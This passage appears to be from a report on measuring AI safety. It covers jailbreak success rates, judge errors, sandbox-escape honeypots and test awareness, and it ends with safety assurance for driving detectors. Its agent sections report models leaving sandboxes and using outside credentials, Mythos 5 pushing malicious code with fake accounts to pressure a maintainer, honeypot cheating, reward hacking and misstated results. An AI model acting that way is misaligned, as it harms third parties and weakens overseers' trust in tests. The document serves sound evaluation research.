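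Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many published comparisons of attack success rates do not support the conclusion that the model with the lower rate is safer, because the number of tries, the prompts or the judge differed.

The number of tries matters because, with the random draw in a model's choice of words, the same request can fail once and succeed the next time. If each try succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in K tries is:

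P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)^K

If each try at getting a harmful answer from a model has a 1% chance of success, 100 independent tries will succeed at least once about 63% of the time. The model is equally safe whether it is tested with one try or 100. One published comparison gave an attack method a success rate of 89%, based on 392 answers per request, and its rival a rate of 31%, based on one answer per request. Chouldechova and colleagues gave an older model plain requests, repeating each one 50 times without using any attack. At least one try succeeded for 83% of the requests, close to the 88% that an earlier study had reported for its best attack.

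The formula can't convert a success rate per try into a success rate over many tries, because some requests are more likely to succeed than others. Suppose the average success rate per try is 1%. If every request has a 1% chance, at least one of 100 tries will succeed for about 63% of requests. If one request in 100 always succeeds and the rest never do, the figure is 1%. The calculation for the No Entry signs had the same weakness, since it treated 12 similar images as independent. To compare two models, a tester therefore has to give both the same number of tries.

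Prompts that aren't harmful can spoil a comparison, because a model that correctly answers them will look unsafe. One study used 160 requests that were supposed to violate AI companies' policies. Chouldechova and colleagues found that some of them asked for things like tips on using dating apps. Of the ten requests about political activity, they judged that only one clearly broke OpenAI's policy, seven were borderline and two were clearly allowed.

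Differences between judges are harder to spot, because they can arise even when both models face the same one. Let α be the true success rate, TPR the share of harmful answers that the judge recognises, and FPR the share of harmless answers that it wrongly labels harmful. On average, the measured rate is:

Measured rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

In an example from the paper, attacks truly succeed half the time against both of two systems, and the judge is right about 80% of the answers from each. These figures are consistent with the following error rates:

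| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 50% | 50% |
| Harmful answers recognised | 76% | 90% |
| Harmless answers wrongly flagged | 16% | 30% |
| Measured success rate | 46% | 60% |

System B looks considerably less safe, but the two systems differ only in how the judge classifies their answers. Similarly, in practice, the developers of one attack noticed that their judges often misclassified a safe kind of answer from Claude 2.1 as harmful, but rarely did so with other models. A tester who knows both error rates for each system can solve the equation for α, but Chouldechova and colleagues say that researchers rarely measure these rates separately.

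### How often judging models are wrong

Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thy Judge*, compared four judging models with the majority verdict of three people on 100 answers, half of them harmful. They then had another model rewrite the answers as stories without changing their content. Human labels stayed the same, but three of the four judges missed more harmful answers:

| Judging model | Harmful answers missed | Harmless answers flagged | Harmful answers missed, story style |
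|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 2% | 12% | 12% |
| LLaMA Guard 3 | 4% | 12% | 2% |
| HarmBench's judge | 12% | 22% | 36% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% | 10% | 70% |

Each percentage is based on 50 answers, so one answer changes it by 2 points. ShieldGemma missed too many unsafe answers for sampling chance to explain. A developer who used it to judge answers could halve a model's apparent unsafe rate without making the model any safer.

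As models improve, false alarms become a larger problem than missed harmful answers. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 1% of prompts, and WildGuard has the error rates in the table. The measured rate would be 0.98 × 1% + 0.12 × 99%, or about 12.9%, and more than nine in ten flagged answers would be harmless. In practice, the measured rate would probably be lower, because most answers from a safe model are plain refusals. *HarmMetric Eval* (2025) found that judging models recognise refusals well, but overrate the harm of irrelevant answers and of answers that promise help but give none.

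Repeated attempts make a false alarm more likely. A judge that wrongly flags 5% of harmless answers will flag at least one out of 50 about 92% of the time, provided its errors are independent. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) corrects reported success rates by multiplying them by the judge's precision, the share of flagged answers that are really harmful. In one case, the attack with the highest reported rate had the lowest after this correction. The paper recommends collecting several flagged answers per request instead of stopping at the first.

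Judging models' errors also depend on the kind of harm. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that these models were better at identifying open violence than unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance. Different models gave different verdicts, and the same model sometimes changed its verdict when it judged the same material again. A single error rate for a judge is therefore not enough to correct a benchmark that covers many kinds of harm.

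### Benchmark scores and behaviour in use

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, provides the most direct evidence on whether such tests predict behaviour in use. It compares two kinds of test for models of the GPT-5 series. The conventional test used difficult prompts from real conversations in which earlier models had misbehaved, while the new one used a representative sample of recent conversations. The researchers cut off each conversation after a user message and had the unreleased model write the next answer. A judging model labelled these answers and, after release, labelled the new model's real conversations in the same way.

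The researchers looked at kinds of misbehaviour whose rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 after release. In the categories that both tests covered, the difficult prompts predicted the direction of the change correctly 54% of the time, barely better than chance, while the simulation did so 92% of the time. Difficult prompts may mislead because of how developers select them. Suppose an old model fails half the time on each of 200 prompts, and the developer keeps the 100 on which it failed. An equally unsafe new model will fail on about 50 of these, and so appear to be twice as safe.

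The simulation predicted exact rates less well. For GPT-5.4, its predictions for only 11 of 20 categories were more accurate than assuming that nothing would change. It predicted that one form of reward hacking (earning credit without properly doing the task) would occur 1.7 times per 100,000 answers, but the actual rate was 35.2. OpenAI was also testing its own method on its own models. The result for difficult prompts is still a serious warning because these prompts came from real users, unlike those in many public benchmarks. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test.

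Even this study does not link test scores to harm. Its outcome is a label assigned by a judging model, and it has no data on injuries, financial losses or user complaints. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that benchmark performance alone does not reliably predict real-world behaviour. It cites a medical study in which models with strong benchmark results still gave unsafe or ambiguous answers in a set of more than 300,000 real interactions. That study comes closer to measuring harm, but it also assesses the answers rather than what happened to the patients. There is little evidence on whether models with better safety scores cause less harm or attract fewer complaints.

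*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* suggests at least converting scores into estimates of exposure in real use. Suppose a model answers 10% of a benchmark's harmful requests, and one real conversation in 1,000 contains such a request. If the benchmark's requests are typical of the real ones, the model will give about 100 unsafe answers per million conversations. A model that answers 5% but receives such requests four times as often will give about 200. To estimate the rate of harm, a developer would also have to know how many of those answers people act on and what happens when they do.

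## Rates of harmful conduct by AI agents in staged tests

An AI agent runs commands, edits files and sends messages, so its developers need to know what it will do as well as what it will answer. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) considers it much harder to test whether a model will misbehave than to test what it is able to do.

The usual method is a staged test. Testers give an agent an ordinary task in a simulated workplace and leave it an opportunity to do harm, such as a password that it has no permission to use. They repeat this many times with variations and compute:

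Conduct rate = runs in which the agent took the harmful action ÷ all runs

If the agent uses the password in 12 of 400 runs, its conduct rate is 3%. Judging models often decide which runs count, so their errors affect this metric too. Unlike a pedestrian detector, the agent may also recognise or suspect that it is being tested, which is called test awareness, and may then act differently than it would in real work.

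### Tempting agents out of a sandbox

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, runs a staged test called Siren on new models before release. Siren measures whether agents escape sandboxes, the isolated environments that limit which files, tools and networks they can reach. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes how the testers weaken a sandbox on purpose and place something outside it that would help the agent finish a routine task.

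According to the Chinese news report *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (杨, 2026), Siren has 26 flawed sandboxes and more than 1,700 scenarios. The object outside the sandbox may be a file, a login credential or a simulated internet service. The instructions may stress urgency or ask the agent to search for something, but they never tell or allow it to leave the sandbox. A second, hardened sandbox around the first protects real systems. The agents run without the safeguards of Anthropic's commercial products.

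Siren counts three things: whether the agent reaches or tries to reach outside, whether it uses what it finds there, and whether it does so without a reasonable justification. Help Net Security, in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), gives rates for the use of outside credentials or files in a deliberately weakened sandbox. These are probably Siren's count of use, because they lie between the other two counts. The table sets them beside the rates of unjustified use that 杨 reports:

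| Model | Used credentials or files from outside | Used them without justification |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 39% | 25.8% |
| Opus 5.5 | 3.3% | between 0.6% and 1.6% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% | between 0.6% and 1.6% |

If each model faced 1,700 scenarios once, Mythos 5 used something from outside in about 660 of them, Opus 5.5 in 56 and Mythos 5.2 in 53. Chance could easily produce the gap of three scenarios between Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2, but not the gap of about 600 between those two and Mythos 5. The true uncertainty is larger than it would be for 1,700 independent scenarios, because many of them share one of the 26 sandboxes and so resemble one another.

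The newer models still reached outside the sandbox, or tried to, in 21% to 32% of scenarios. That range is the more relevant figure for containment, while the 0.6% to 1.6% from the same runs is more relevant to bad intentions. Looking around outside the sandbox may be innocent troubleshooting, but it also shows that the sandbox failed to contain the model.

The rates also depend heavily on the instructions. When the testers described the sandbox and its limits in the system prompt, and told the agent to stop and report if it lacked permission, the models reached outside the sandbox 68% to 96% less often. For the newest models, the rate dropped to about 2% or lower. Adding a tool for reporting weaknesses and an automatic check on each command brought unjustified use down to 0% for five models and 0.1% for Mythos 5. A measured rate therefore applies only to a model with the instructions and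 safeguards used in the test, so a company that deploys the same model with a vaguer prompt can't rely on the lower figure.

### How much a low rate can hide

UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model acts as its developers intend. If agents behave better when they suspect a test, a low rate of harmful conduct may mostly describe how they behave under observation.

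Suppose that testers run an agent 1,000 times. It shows test awareness in 960 runs, and 30 runs go wrong. If all 30 are among the aware runs, none of the 40 unaware runs went wrong. If all 30 are among the unaware runs, the rate there is 30 ÷ 40, or 75%. The overall rate of 3% is compatible with both. With r for the overall rate and a for the share of aware runs:

Highest possible rate among unaware runs = r ÷ (1 − a), or 100% if that is lower

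The 75% is an upper bound, and the example gives no reason to think it more likely than 3% or 0%. A tester who recorded awareness separately for each run could count harmful unaware runs directly instead of relying on the bound, but the resulting rate would be imprecise. If one of the 40 unaware runs had involved harmful conduct, the rate would be 2.5%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.4% to 13%. The unaware runs may also be unusual, since an agent that finishes quickly, for instance, has less time both to become suspicious and to misbehave.

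The published figures of 96% and 3.1% cannot go into this formula, because they come from tests with different scenarios. The 96% also includes every case in which the model considered that it might be in a test, which is much weaker than concluding that it was.

A stricter definition gives a lower figure. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes how Anthropic examined transcripts from its automated audits of Mythos 5.2. An investigator with tools for reading the network's internal states reviewed each transcript, and a judge scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the model treated the situation as a test and this affected a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

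If 43% of runs were aware in this sense and 3% of all runs went wrong, at most 5.3% of the others could have gone wrong. This limit is much lower than 75%, but it leaves out the most important runs, the 43% in which awareness changed what the model did. For those runs, the score does not show whether the model would otherwise have done something harmful or merely something different. The post by cheema similarly argues that Anthropic measured how common test awareness was but offered little or no estimate of how much, or in which direction, it changed the model's conduct. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that test awareness may be more common than the company believes.

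### The July 2026 incident and its replay

Test awareness can also make conduct worse, because an agent that thinks its surroundings are fictional may see no harm in attacking them. In July 2026, UK AISI asked several models to retrieve protected data from a simulated network as a cybersecurity challenge. The testers had deliberately left internet access on and switched off the models' cyber safeguards. In 10 of the 122 runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations.

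Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other 2. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs. That is a rate of 21% (95% confidence interval about 11% to 35%), compared with 8% for all models together. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting the code. The institute found no real-world harm.

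The institute's researchers were at first unsure how far Mythos 5 "believed it was in a fictional test scenario", according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). If it had attacked only because it thought the maintainer was fictional, the incident would be weak evidence of how it treats people it knows to be real.

UK AISI therefore replayed the scenario in a simulation and varied what the model knew. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (UK AISI, 2026) reports that telling Mythos 5 that the target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the attack rate. The technical report, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), adds that the model often reasoned that its targets were part of the evaluation and gave invalid justifications for this. It also often attacked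 in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies showed similar results, though less prominently.

This is good evidence against dismissing the attacks as play-acting. If the attacks had been caused by a mistaken belief that the target was fictional, correcting that belief should have made them rarer. The replay leaves some doubt, because the maintainer in the simulation really was fictional, and a model may not accept everything in its instructions. Its answer to a direct question may also differ from what it assumes during a long task. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat undesired behaviour as important evidence of a failure even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

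One practical reason to follow this advice is that an agent can be wrong about being in a simulation. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four earlier cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error connected it to the real internet. An agent that behaves well only when it thinks the consequences are real would not have been safe in those cases.

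Newer Claude models attacked less often in the institute's replay, but more often mentioned that they were in a test. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether better training or test awareness explains the improvement. The attack rates alone cannot settle this, because training and test awareness changed at the same time. 杨 reports that Anthropic thinks training on respecting boundaries may have helped improve results on Siren, but has not fully established the cause.

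Newer models do not always have lower rates of harmful conduct. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that in a separate series of simulations before its release, GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks at a higher rate than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. If test awareness generally reduced such conduct, it did not reduce it enough to hide this difference.

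### Telling the agent that it is in a test

Researchers can measure the effect of awareness more directly by changing one cue and leaving the rest of the test alone. The replay did this by making the target seem more real. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, did the reverse and added a line at the top of the prompt which stated that the environment was part of a benchmark for agent behaviour. The task was a honeypot, a staged task with a tempting way to cheat. The share of runs in which the model took the shortcut was:

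| Model | Without the line | With the line |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) states that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, so the result is relevant to the sandbox figures. Fable has stronger safeguards against misuse. The fivefold drop shows that the newer model's conduct can depend on a cue that hardly affected its predecessor.

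However, the test covered only one environment, and peralice chose the line because it had been the most telling change in an earlier experiment. A sentence about measuring behaviour may also remind the model that cheating is unwelcome, whether or not the model thinks it is being tested. A control sentence that discourages cheating without mentioning a benchmark would help separate the two explanations. The effect could also be larger than the table shows, since the model may already have been aware of the test in some runs without the line.

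Cheating rates on honeypots may not show how models compare on ordinary tasks. On a collection of honeypots, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs and Opus 5.5 in about 30%. Fable 5.2 also cheated on a programming task that had exploitable flaws but was not designed as a honeypot. From this and a reading of the transcripts, peralice tentatively concludes that Fable 5.2 lies, overclaims and exploits weak scoring about as often as Opus 5.5. Some of Fable 5.2's cheating was easy to overlook because it had described its solution with numbers that differed from those in its code.

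### Making tests harder to recognise

Testers can try to remove cues that reveal a test, such as implausibly convenient passwords, companies with no history or colleagues who never reply, but more realism can make a test more dangerous. The July 2026 challenge included the real internet, so actions had real consequences, and the institute no longer enables internet access by default. For its tests of GPT-6 Astra, UK AISI instead had language models simulate the whole environment so that no action could affect anyone. Such a simulation has to stay consistent through a long task, because any contradiction may reveal that it isn't real.

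Tests built from real use avoid much of this problem, because the users, their requests and their odd habits are real. In the deployment simulation by Williams and colleagues at OpenAI, the unreleased model continued recent conversations with actual users. This is harder to do with agents. A chatbot needs only the conversation so far to write its next answer, but an agent's next command has to return a result, which the tester must invent if the original files and services are no longer available. Recorded work also contains few opportunities for serious harm. If one task in 10,000 offers such an opportunity, a sample of 50,000 tasks will contain about five, which is too few to measure how often an agent acts harmfully.

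Another approach leaves the test as it is and changes the model's internal signals. Researchers record the activity of a network's neurons on prompts that look like tests and on prompts that look like real use. The difference between the averages gives a direction v that roughly corresponds to test awareness. During the staged test, they subtract a multiple of it from the activity h:

h′ = h − c · v

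The constant c sets the strength of the intervention. If the rate of harmful conduct rises from 3% to 10% after the subtraction, awareness may have been lowering it.

Hua, Qin and colleagues tested this method on a planted behaviour in *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act Like They Are Deployed* (2025). They trained a model to add type hints (notes on the kind of value a variable holds) to its code when it recognised an evaluation but not in ordinary use. This let them check whether the intervention restored the ordinary behaviour, and it did, even when the prompt contained a cue that the model had learned to associate with tests. They took the steering direction from the model before this training, so the method did not depend on examples of the planted behaviour.

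Type hints are harmless and easy to count, and a tendency that arises by accident in training may be harder to affect by subtraction than a planted one. If the direction subtracted to reduce awareness also partly represents caution, removing it could cause misconduct that would never occur in use. Testers can check for general damage by subtracting a random direction of the same size, but this control would not reveal an overlap with caution.

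For UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, researchers interviewed 25 experts from AI companies, government, universities and non-profits, who disagreed about whether honeypots, a kind of staged test, provide meaningful evidence. The institute also reports that frontier models are increasingly able to recognise tests and adjust their behaviour.

### From staged rates to conduct in use

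Even a test that no agent could recognise would not give the rate of harm in deployment, because staged tests contain far more temptation than ordinary work. A rough conversion is:

Rate in use = share of tasks with an opportunity × conduct rate when there is one

If an agent acts harmfully in 3% of staged tests and one task in 10,000 gives it the opportunity, harmful conduct would occur about three times per million tasks. If test awareness had lowered the staged rate fivefold, as the added line did for Fable 5.2, the figure would be 15 per million. If opportunities were a hundred times as common, it would be 300 per million, even if test awareness had no effect. An error in the estimated share of tasks that offer an opportunity can therefore matter more than the entire effect of test awareness.

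Monitoring of actual use provides a check on staged tests, but its rates have different denominators. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports that some kinds of unwanted action occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, and that these actions served the user's task rather than a goal of the model's own. The same model used outside resources without justification in 12.7% of Siren's scenarios. The two rates are compatible because few completions present incentives like those in Siren's scenarios, and one agent task can consist of many completions.

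Counting incidents in old records has the same problem. After the four cases of unauthorised access, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for others. A first stage flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the same four cases and no others of similar or greater severity. Four in 481 million is not a rate of harmful conduct, because in most of the transcripts the model had no way to reach a real system. The search may also have missed cases. An earlier search of roughly 141,000 transcripts missed the fourth case because it left out the set of transcripts that contained it.

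The best check is to publish a forecast before release and compare it with what happens after. Williams and colleagues did this for the GPT-5 series, and they predicted the direction of changes better than exact rates. The actual rate of reward hacking was about 21 times their forecast. If a forecast of three harmful actions per million agent tasks were as far off, the actual number would be more than 60. Until developers have made and checked such forecasts for agents with access to real systems, a falling rate of harmful conduct is better evidence that a new model improves on its predecessor in the tested scenarios than that its rate of harm in use is acceptably low.

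## Combining several metrics in one safety argument

A pedestrian detector can be well calibrated and still miss people at night. Another can withstand small changes to every test image although neither its training data nor its tests included a wheelchair user. Developers therefore combine several metrics in an assurance argument. Burton sorts the evidence for such an argument into four kinds:

- Measured failure rate: the share of test inputs on which the function breaks its safety contract.
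- Tests of particular weaknesses: how errors cluster, which conditions trigger them, and how robust the function is.
- Safety measures in operation: runtime monitors, plausibility checks, comparison with other sensors, or a lower speed in bad weather.
- Safety measures in design: better training data, a more suitable network, or a narrower operating domain.

The metric for a safety measure in operation is its diagnostic coverage, the share of dangerous errors of a given type that it catches. Suppose a detector misses 2% of pedestrians, and a comparison with radar data catches 90% of these misses:

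Uncaught misses = 2% × (1 − 0.9) = 0.2%

This calculation also needs evidence about where the detector's misses occur. Suppose half of them involve people in the open, where the radar catches 99%, and half involve people beside parked cars, where it catches 81%. The radar still catches 90% of the misses overall, but people beside parked cars account for 95% of those it doesn't catch. In a district where the detector misses twice as many people beside parked cars, the share missed by both the detector and the radar rises from 0.2% to 0.39%.

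Burton matches types of error with safety measures and metrics. For example, a developer who corrects unreliable confidence scores should report the remaining error and remaining accuracy rates. If no check during operation can catch a type of error, the design has to meet a stricter target for it. False alarms are often easier to filter out than misses, so a developer may accept more false alarms to reduce misses. Burton does not set target values or explain how to calculate how strong the combined evidence is.

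### Belief, disbelief and uncertainty

Herd and Burton (2024), in *Can you trust your ML metrics?*, attempt such a calculation with subjective logic, a form of probabilistic logic that keeps track of missing evidence. Its basic unit is an opinion about a claim, which consists of three numbers that add up to 1. With r results for the claim and s against it:

Belief = r ÷ (r + s + 2)

Disbelief = s ÷ (r + s + 2)

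Uncertainty = 2 ÷ (r + s + 2)

The 2 is a convention. A larger number would make uncertainty fall more slowly as results accumulate.

Suppose one network classifies 99 of 100 images correctly and another 990 of 1,000:

| | 99 of 100 | 990 of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Measured accuracy | 99% | 99% |
| Belief | 0.971 | 0.988 |
| Disbelief | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| Uncertainty | 0.020 | 0.002 |
| Probability that true accuracy exceeds 98% | 0.60 | 0.99 |

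The bottom row comes from a beta distribution, which shows how plausible each value p of the true accuracy is after the test. Its height at p is proportional to p^r · (1 − p)^s if every accuracy between 0 and 1 was equally plausible before the test (a uniform prior). A network with a true accuracy of 97% would get at least 99 of 100 images right about one time in five, but would almost never get at least 990 of 1,000 right.

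### Doubts about a traffic-sign detector

Herd and Burton applied the method to a network that recognises German traffic signs. They imagined it in a car that drives itself on motorways and returns control to the driver at construction sites, so missing a construction sign is dangerous. The network recognised 470 of 480 construction signs, a recall of 98%. The method converts these counts into a belief of 0.975, a disbelief of 0.021 and an uncertainty of 0.004.

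They then carried doubts about calibration and data into this opinion by trust discounting, which treats another metric as a degree of trust in the recall figure. With t for the belief in the other metric:

New belief = t × old belief

New disbelief = t × old disbelief

New uncertainty = 1 − new belief − new disbelief

For calibration they used the Brier score, which was 0.004 for construction signs and gave a t of 0.995. For data coverage they measured nothing and tried out a range of values instead. The lower limits for recall were:

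| Evidence taken into account | Lower limit for recall |
|---|---|
| 480 test images | 95.6% |
| Images and calibration | 94% |
| Images, calibration and an assumed coverage of 99% | 91% |
| Images, calibration and an assumed coverage of 90% | 70% |

Herd and Burton conclude that a safety engineer should assume a recall of at most 94%. The paper describes its limits as those of a 95% interval, but 95.6% is the lower end of a 99% interval for these data. A 95% interval would start at about 96.2%. The paper also prints an uncertainty of 0.0002 for calibration where its formula gives 0.004. The two slips roughly cancel, and correcting both still gives about 94%. (Fraunhofer IKS's *Metrics as an indicator of AI safety*, a summary by Herd's research institute, gives about 95%.)

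A bigger problem is that the discounts may have no meaningful basis. With an assumed coverage of 90%, the final opinion is as uncertain as one from a test with about 17 images, although the network was tested on 480. If the untested conditions made up 10% of driving and the network missed every sign in them, 96% recall elsewhere would still give an overall recall of about 86%, well above the method's 70%. The untested conditions could be more common than that, but the formula doesn't account for how common they are.

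The discount for calibration is also doubtful. Herd and Burton reason that poor calibration may lead to misclassifications and so distort recall. But recall depends only on which answers are right or wrong, so rescaling the confidence scores does not change it as long as the same class still scores highest. The ten missed signs also worsen the Brier score, so the calculation penalises them twice.

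Expert judgement is therefore needed to choose which metrics should discount which others, by what rule, and which conditions belong on the coverage list. Herd and Heinemann (2026) also relied on judgement in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*. Their detector found 2,334 of 2,440 traffic cones, which gives an uncertainty of only 0.0008. They added more uncertainty by hand because they did not know enough about the quality of the dataset.

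### Missing claims found by proof

Discounting cannot help if the argument lacks a necessary claim. In *Logically Sound Arguments for the Effectiveness of ML Safety Measures*, Cheng, Schuster and Burton (2021) looked for such gaps with a theorem prover, a program that checks whether a conclusion follows from its premises.

As in the lorry example, the usual overlap score penalises a box that cuts off part of a person no more than one that is too large. Cheng and colleagues therefore defined a detection as safe if the predicted box contains the entire labelled box.

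To meet this condition, they added a step that enlarges every box. The developer works out how much wider and higher each box in the training data would have to be to cover its pedestrian, then applies the largest width and height factors to all boxes in operation. In their example, one box must be 1.9 times as wide, and another 1.8 times as wide and 1.2 times as high, so the car makes every box 1.9 times as wide and 1.2 times as high.

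The argument for this step had two premises:

1. The training data faithfully represent the operating domain.
2. On the training data, the enlarged boxes always cover the labelled boxes.

The desired conclusion was that the enlarged boxes always cover the pedestrians in operation. The theorem prover could not derive it, because nothing in the premises connected the labels with the actual people. If an annotator draws a box that leaves out a pedestrian's arm, the enlarged box may cover the label and still leave out the arm. The proof succeeded after the researchers added two more premises:

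3. On the training data, every label contains the whole pedestrian.
4. If A covers B and B covers C, then A covers C.

The fourth premise is trivial, but the third is a claim about label quality that a developer has to check. Omitting it also matters for numerical methods, because an engineer who was certain of the original two premises might calculate 100% confidence in a conclusion that does not follow from them. Cheng and colleagues therefore treat any combined confidence as an upper bound until someone has shown that the argument is logically complete.

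The proof's conclusion holds only if its premises are true. Cheng and colleagues call their version of the first premise extremely strong, because it requires that whatever holds for the network on the training data also holds in operation. This premise assumes most of what a safety argument has to establish. The second premise is false if the detector misses even one pedestrian in the training data, because there is then no box to enlarge. The enlarged boxes cover 2.28 times the original area and could make a car brake for people who are not in its way. The study did not measure this effect.

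### Separate estimates for each situation

A single opinion about recall can hide large differences between conditions. *CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, August 2026) therefore forms a separate opinion for each situation, such as rain at night. It then combines these opinions into an overall estimate, weighting each by how often its situation occurs.

They tested the method on a recent object detector, YOLOv12, with 10,000 images from the driving collection BDD100K. These are some of the results for people:

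| Situation | Found | Missed | Estimated recall | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All images together | 16,101 | 8,549 | 0.653 | 0.0001 |
| Clear weather, day | 2,758 | 1,484 | 0.650 | 0.0005 |
| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 0.581 | 0.005 |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 0.250 | 0.083 |

The estimates add one success and one failure to the observed counts, so 5 out of 22 becomes 6 out of 24, or 0.25. With so few cases, the 95% interval for recall in fog runs from about 0.10 to 0.44. Even the upper end is far below the overall figure of 0.653, so the weakness is probably real. However, the evidence may be weaker than it looks, because several of the 22 people could come from the same image.

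The weighted overall estimate is also 0.653, because the weights come from the same images. Its uncertainty is 21 times higher than the pooled figure's, because it includes doubt about the rare situations and how often they occur. The separate estimates become more useful when operating conditions differ from those in the dataset. For a fleet that did 90% of its driving on clear days and 10% in fog at dawn or dusk, the estimated recall would be 0.61.

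The method can also be updated with data from operation, even when the car can't identify the weather with certainty. If fog has a probability of 0.8 and clear weather 0.2, a missed pedestrian adds 0.8 of a failure to the record for fog and 0.2 to the record for clear weather.

Wrong weather labels can make the estimated recall in a rare condition both too high and too certain. If 1% of the clear-day results were recorded as fog, the estimated recall in fog would roughly double, from 0.25 to 0.51. The paper reports that uncertainty rises with such mislabelling, but by its own formula the extra results would lower the uncertainty from 0.083 to 0.030.

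Herd and colleagues acknowledge further limits. The estimates give a distant pedestrian as much weight as one in front of the car, and failures may cluster within a situation, for example among people in dark clothing at night. The number of situations also grows quickly as conditions are added. Ten conditions with three values each give 59,049 situations, most of which would have little or no data. As with scenario coverage, the method misses any condition that nobody listed.

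### What AMLAS and ISO/PAS 8800 leave open

AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method from the University of York, covers the whole process from safety requirements to deployment. In *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) explain that developers using AMLAS must state requirements for both performance and robustness, and that a single performance threshold is rarely enough. Developers must also justify the thresholds and verify the model on data that the development team has not used. The earlier *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021) requires a separate argument that the requirements for the model properly reflect those for the system.

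A worked example shows how hard this last step is. A car has to stop at stop signs, and the safety analysis sets three requirements for its detector:

- It correctly detects a stop sign within 80 metres in 95% of frames.
- It reports a stop sign that does not exist in less than 1% of frames.
- It places each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

Paterson and colleagues translate all three requirements into one target, a mean average precision of at least 0.90, which the detector must also reach in rain, fog and glare. But a detector that finds 92% of the signs and never raises a false alarm has an average precision of 0.92. It meets the target but misses 8% of the signs, and the first requirement allows only 5%. They also require the developer to show that the threshold satisfies all three requirements, and in this case the developer could not. Separate targets for recall, false alarms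 and position would be easier to defend.

AMLAS does not prescribe particular metrics or thresholds, and Paterson and colleagues list how to define precise metrics for safety requirements as an open question. Slides from a meeting of the International Federation for Information Processing (IFIP, 2024) listed two similar questions about ISO/PAS 8800, the guidance on AI in road vehicles that AMLAS helped to inform, before it was published: which safety metrics developers should measure, and what acceptance criteria to set for them. According to the critics cited at the start, the published guidance takes such targets as given, so developers must still choose and justify them. *Uncertainty-Aware Evaluation of Quantitative ML Safety Requirements* (2024) also notes that it is often unclear how metrics relate to safety requirements and how to select suitable targets.

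AMLAS was mainly designed for models such as image classifiers, not for large language models. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) explains why traditional safety arguments are difficult to apply to chatbots and agents. Developers discover some of a model's abilities only after training, and often have no agreed correct answer against which to check its outputs. If a company builds on another company's model, that model may also have changed since the tests. The argument then needs a rule for which changes require new evidence, as well as the test results.

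### Evidence from the same data

Combining metrics computed from the same test images can create false confidence. Suppose two teams each report that a network recognised 470 of 480 signs. If they used different images, there are 940 successes in 960 trials, and the probability that true recall exceeds 97% is about 0.95. That probability is only about 0.86 if both teams used the same images, because there are still 470 successes in 480 trials. Adding the two reports together would then count each image twice and overstate the probability as 0.95.

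In *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments*, Herd, Kelly and colleagues (2026) reply that subjective logic has different rules for the two cases. Cumulative fusion, meant for sources that do not overlap, adds up the results. Averaging fusion, meant for dependent sources, leaves the opinion in this example at 470 out of 480.

This answers the objection when the engineer knows how far the evidence overlaps, but often the overlap is less obvious. Two sets of images may have no picture in common but come from the same city, or have labels from annotators who made the same mistakes. The engineer then has to judge which rule is closer to the truth. Collecting some of the evidence independently, as AMLAS requires for verification data, is more reliable than choosing a rule afterwards.

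### Numbers that look firmer than their inputs

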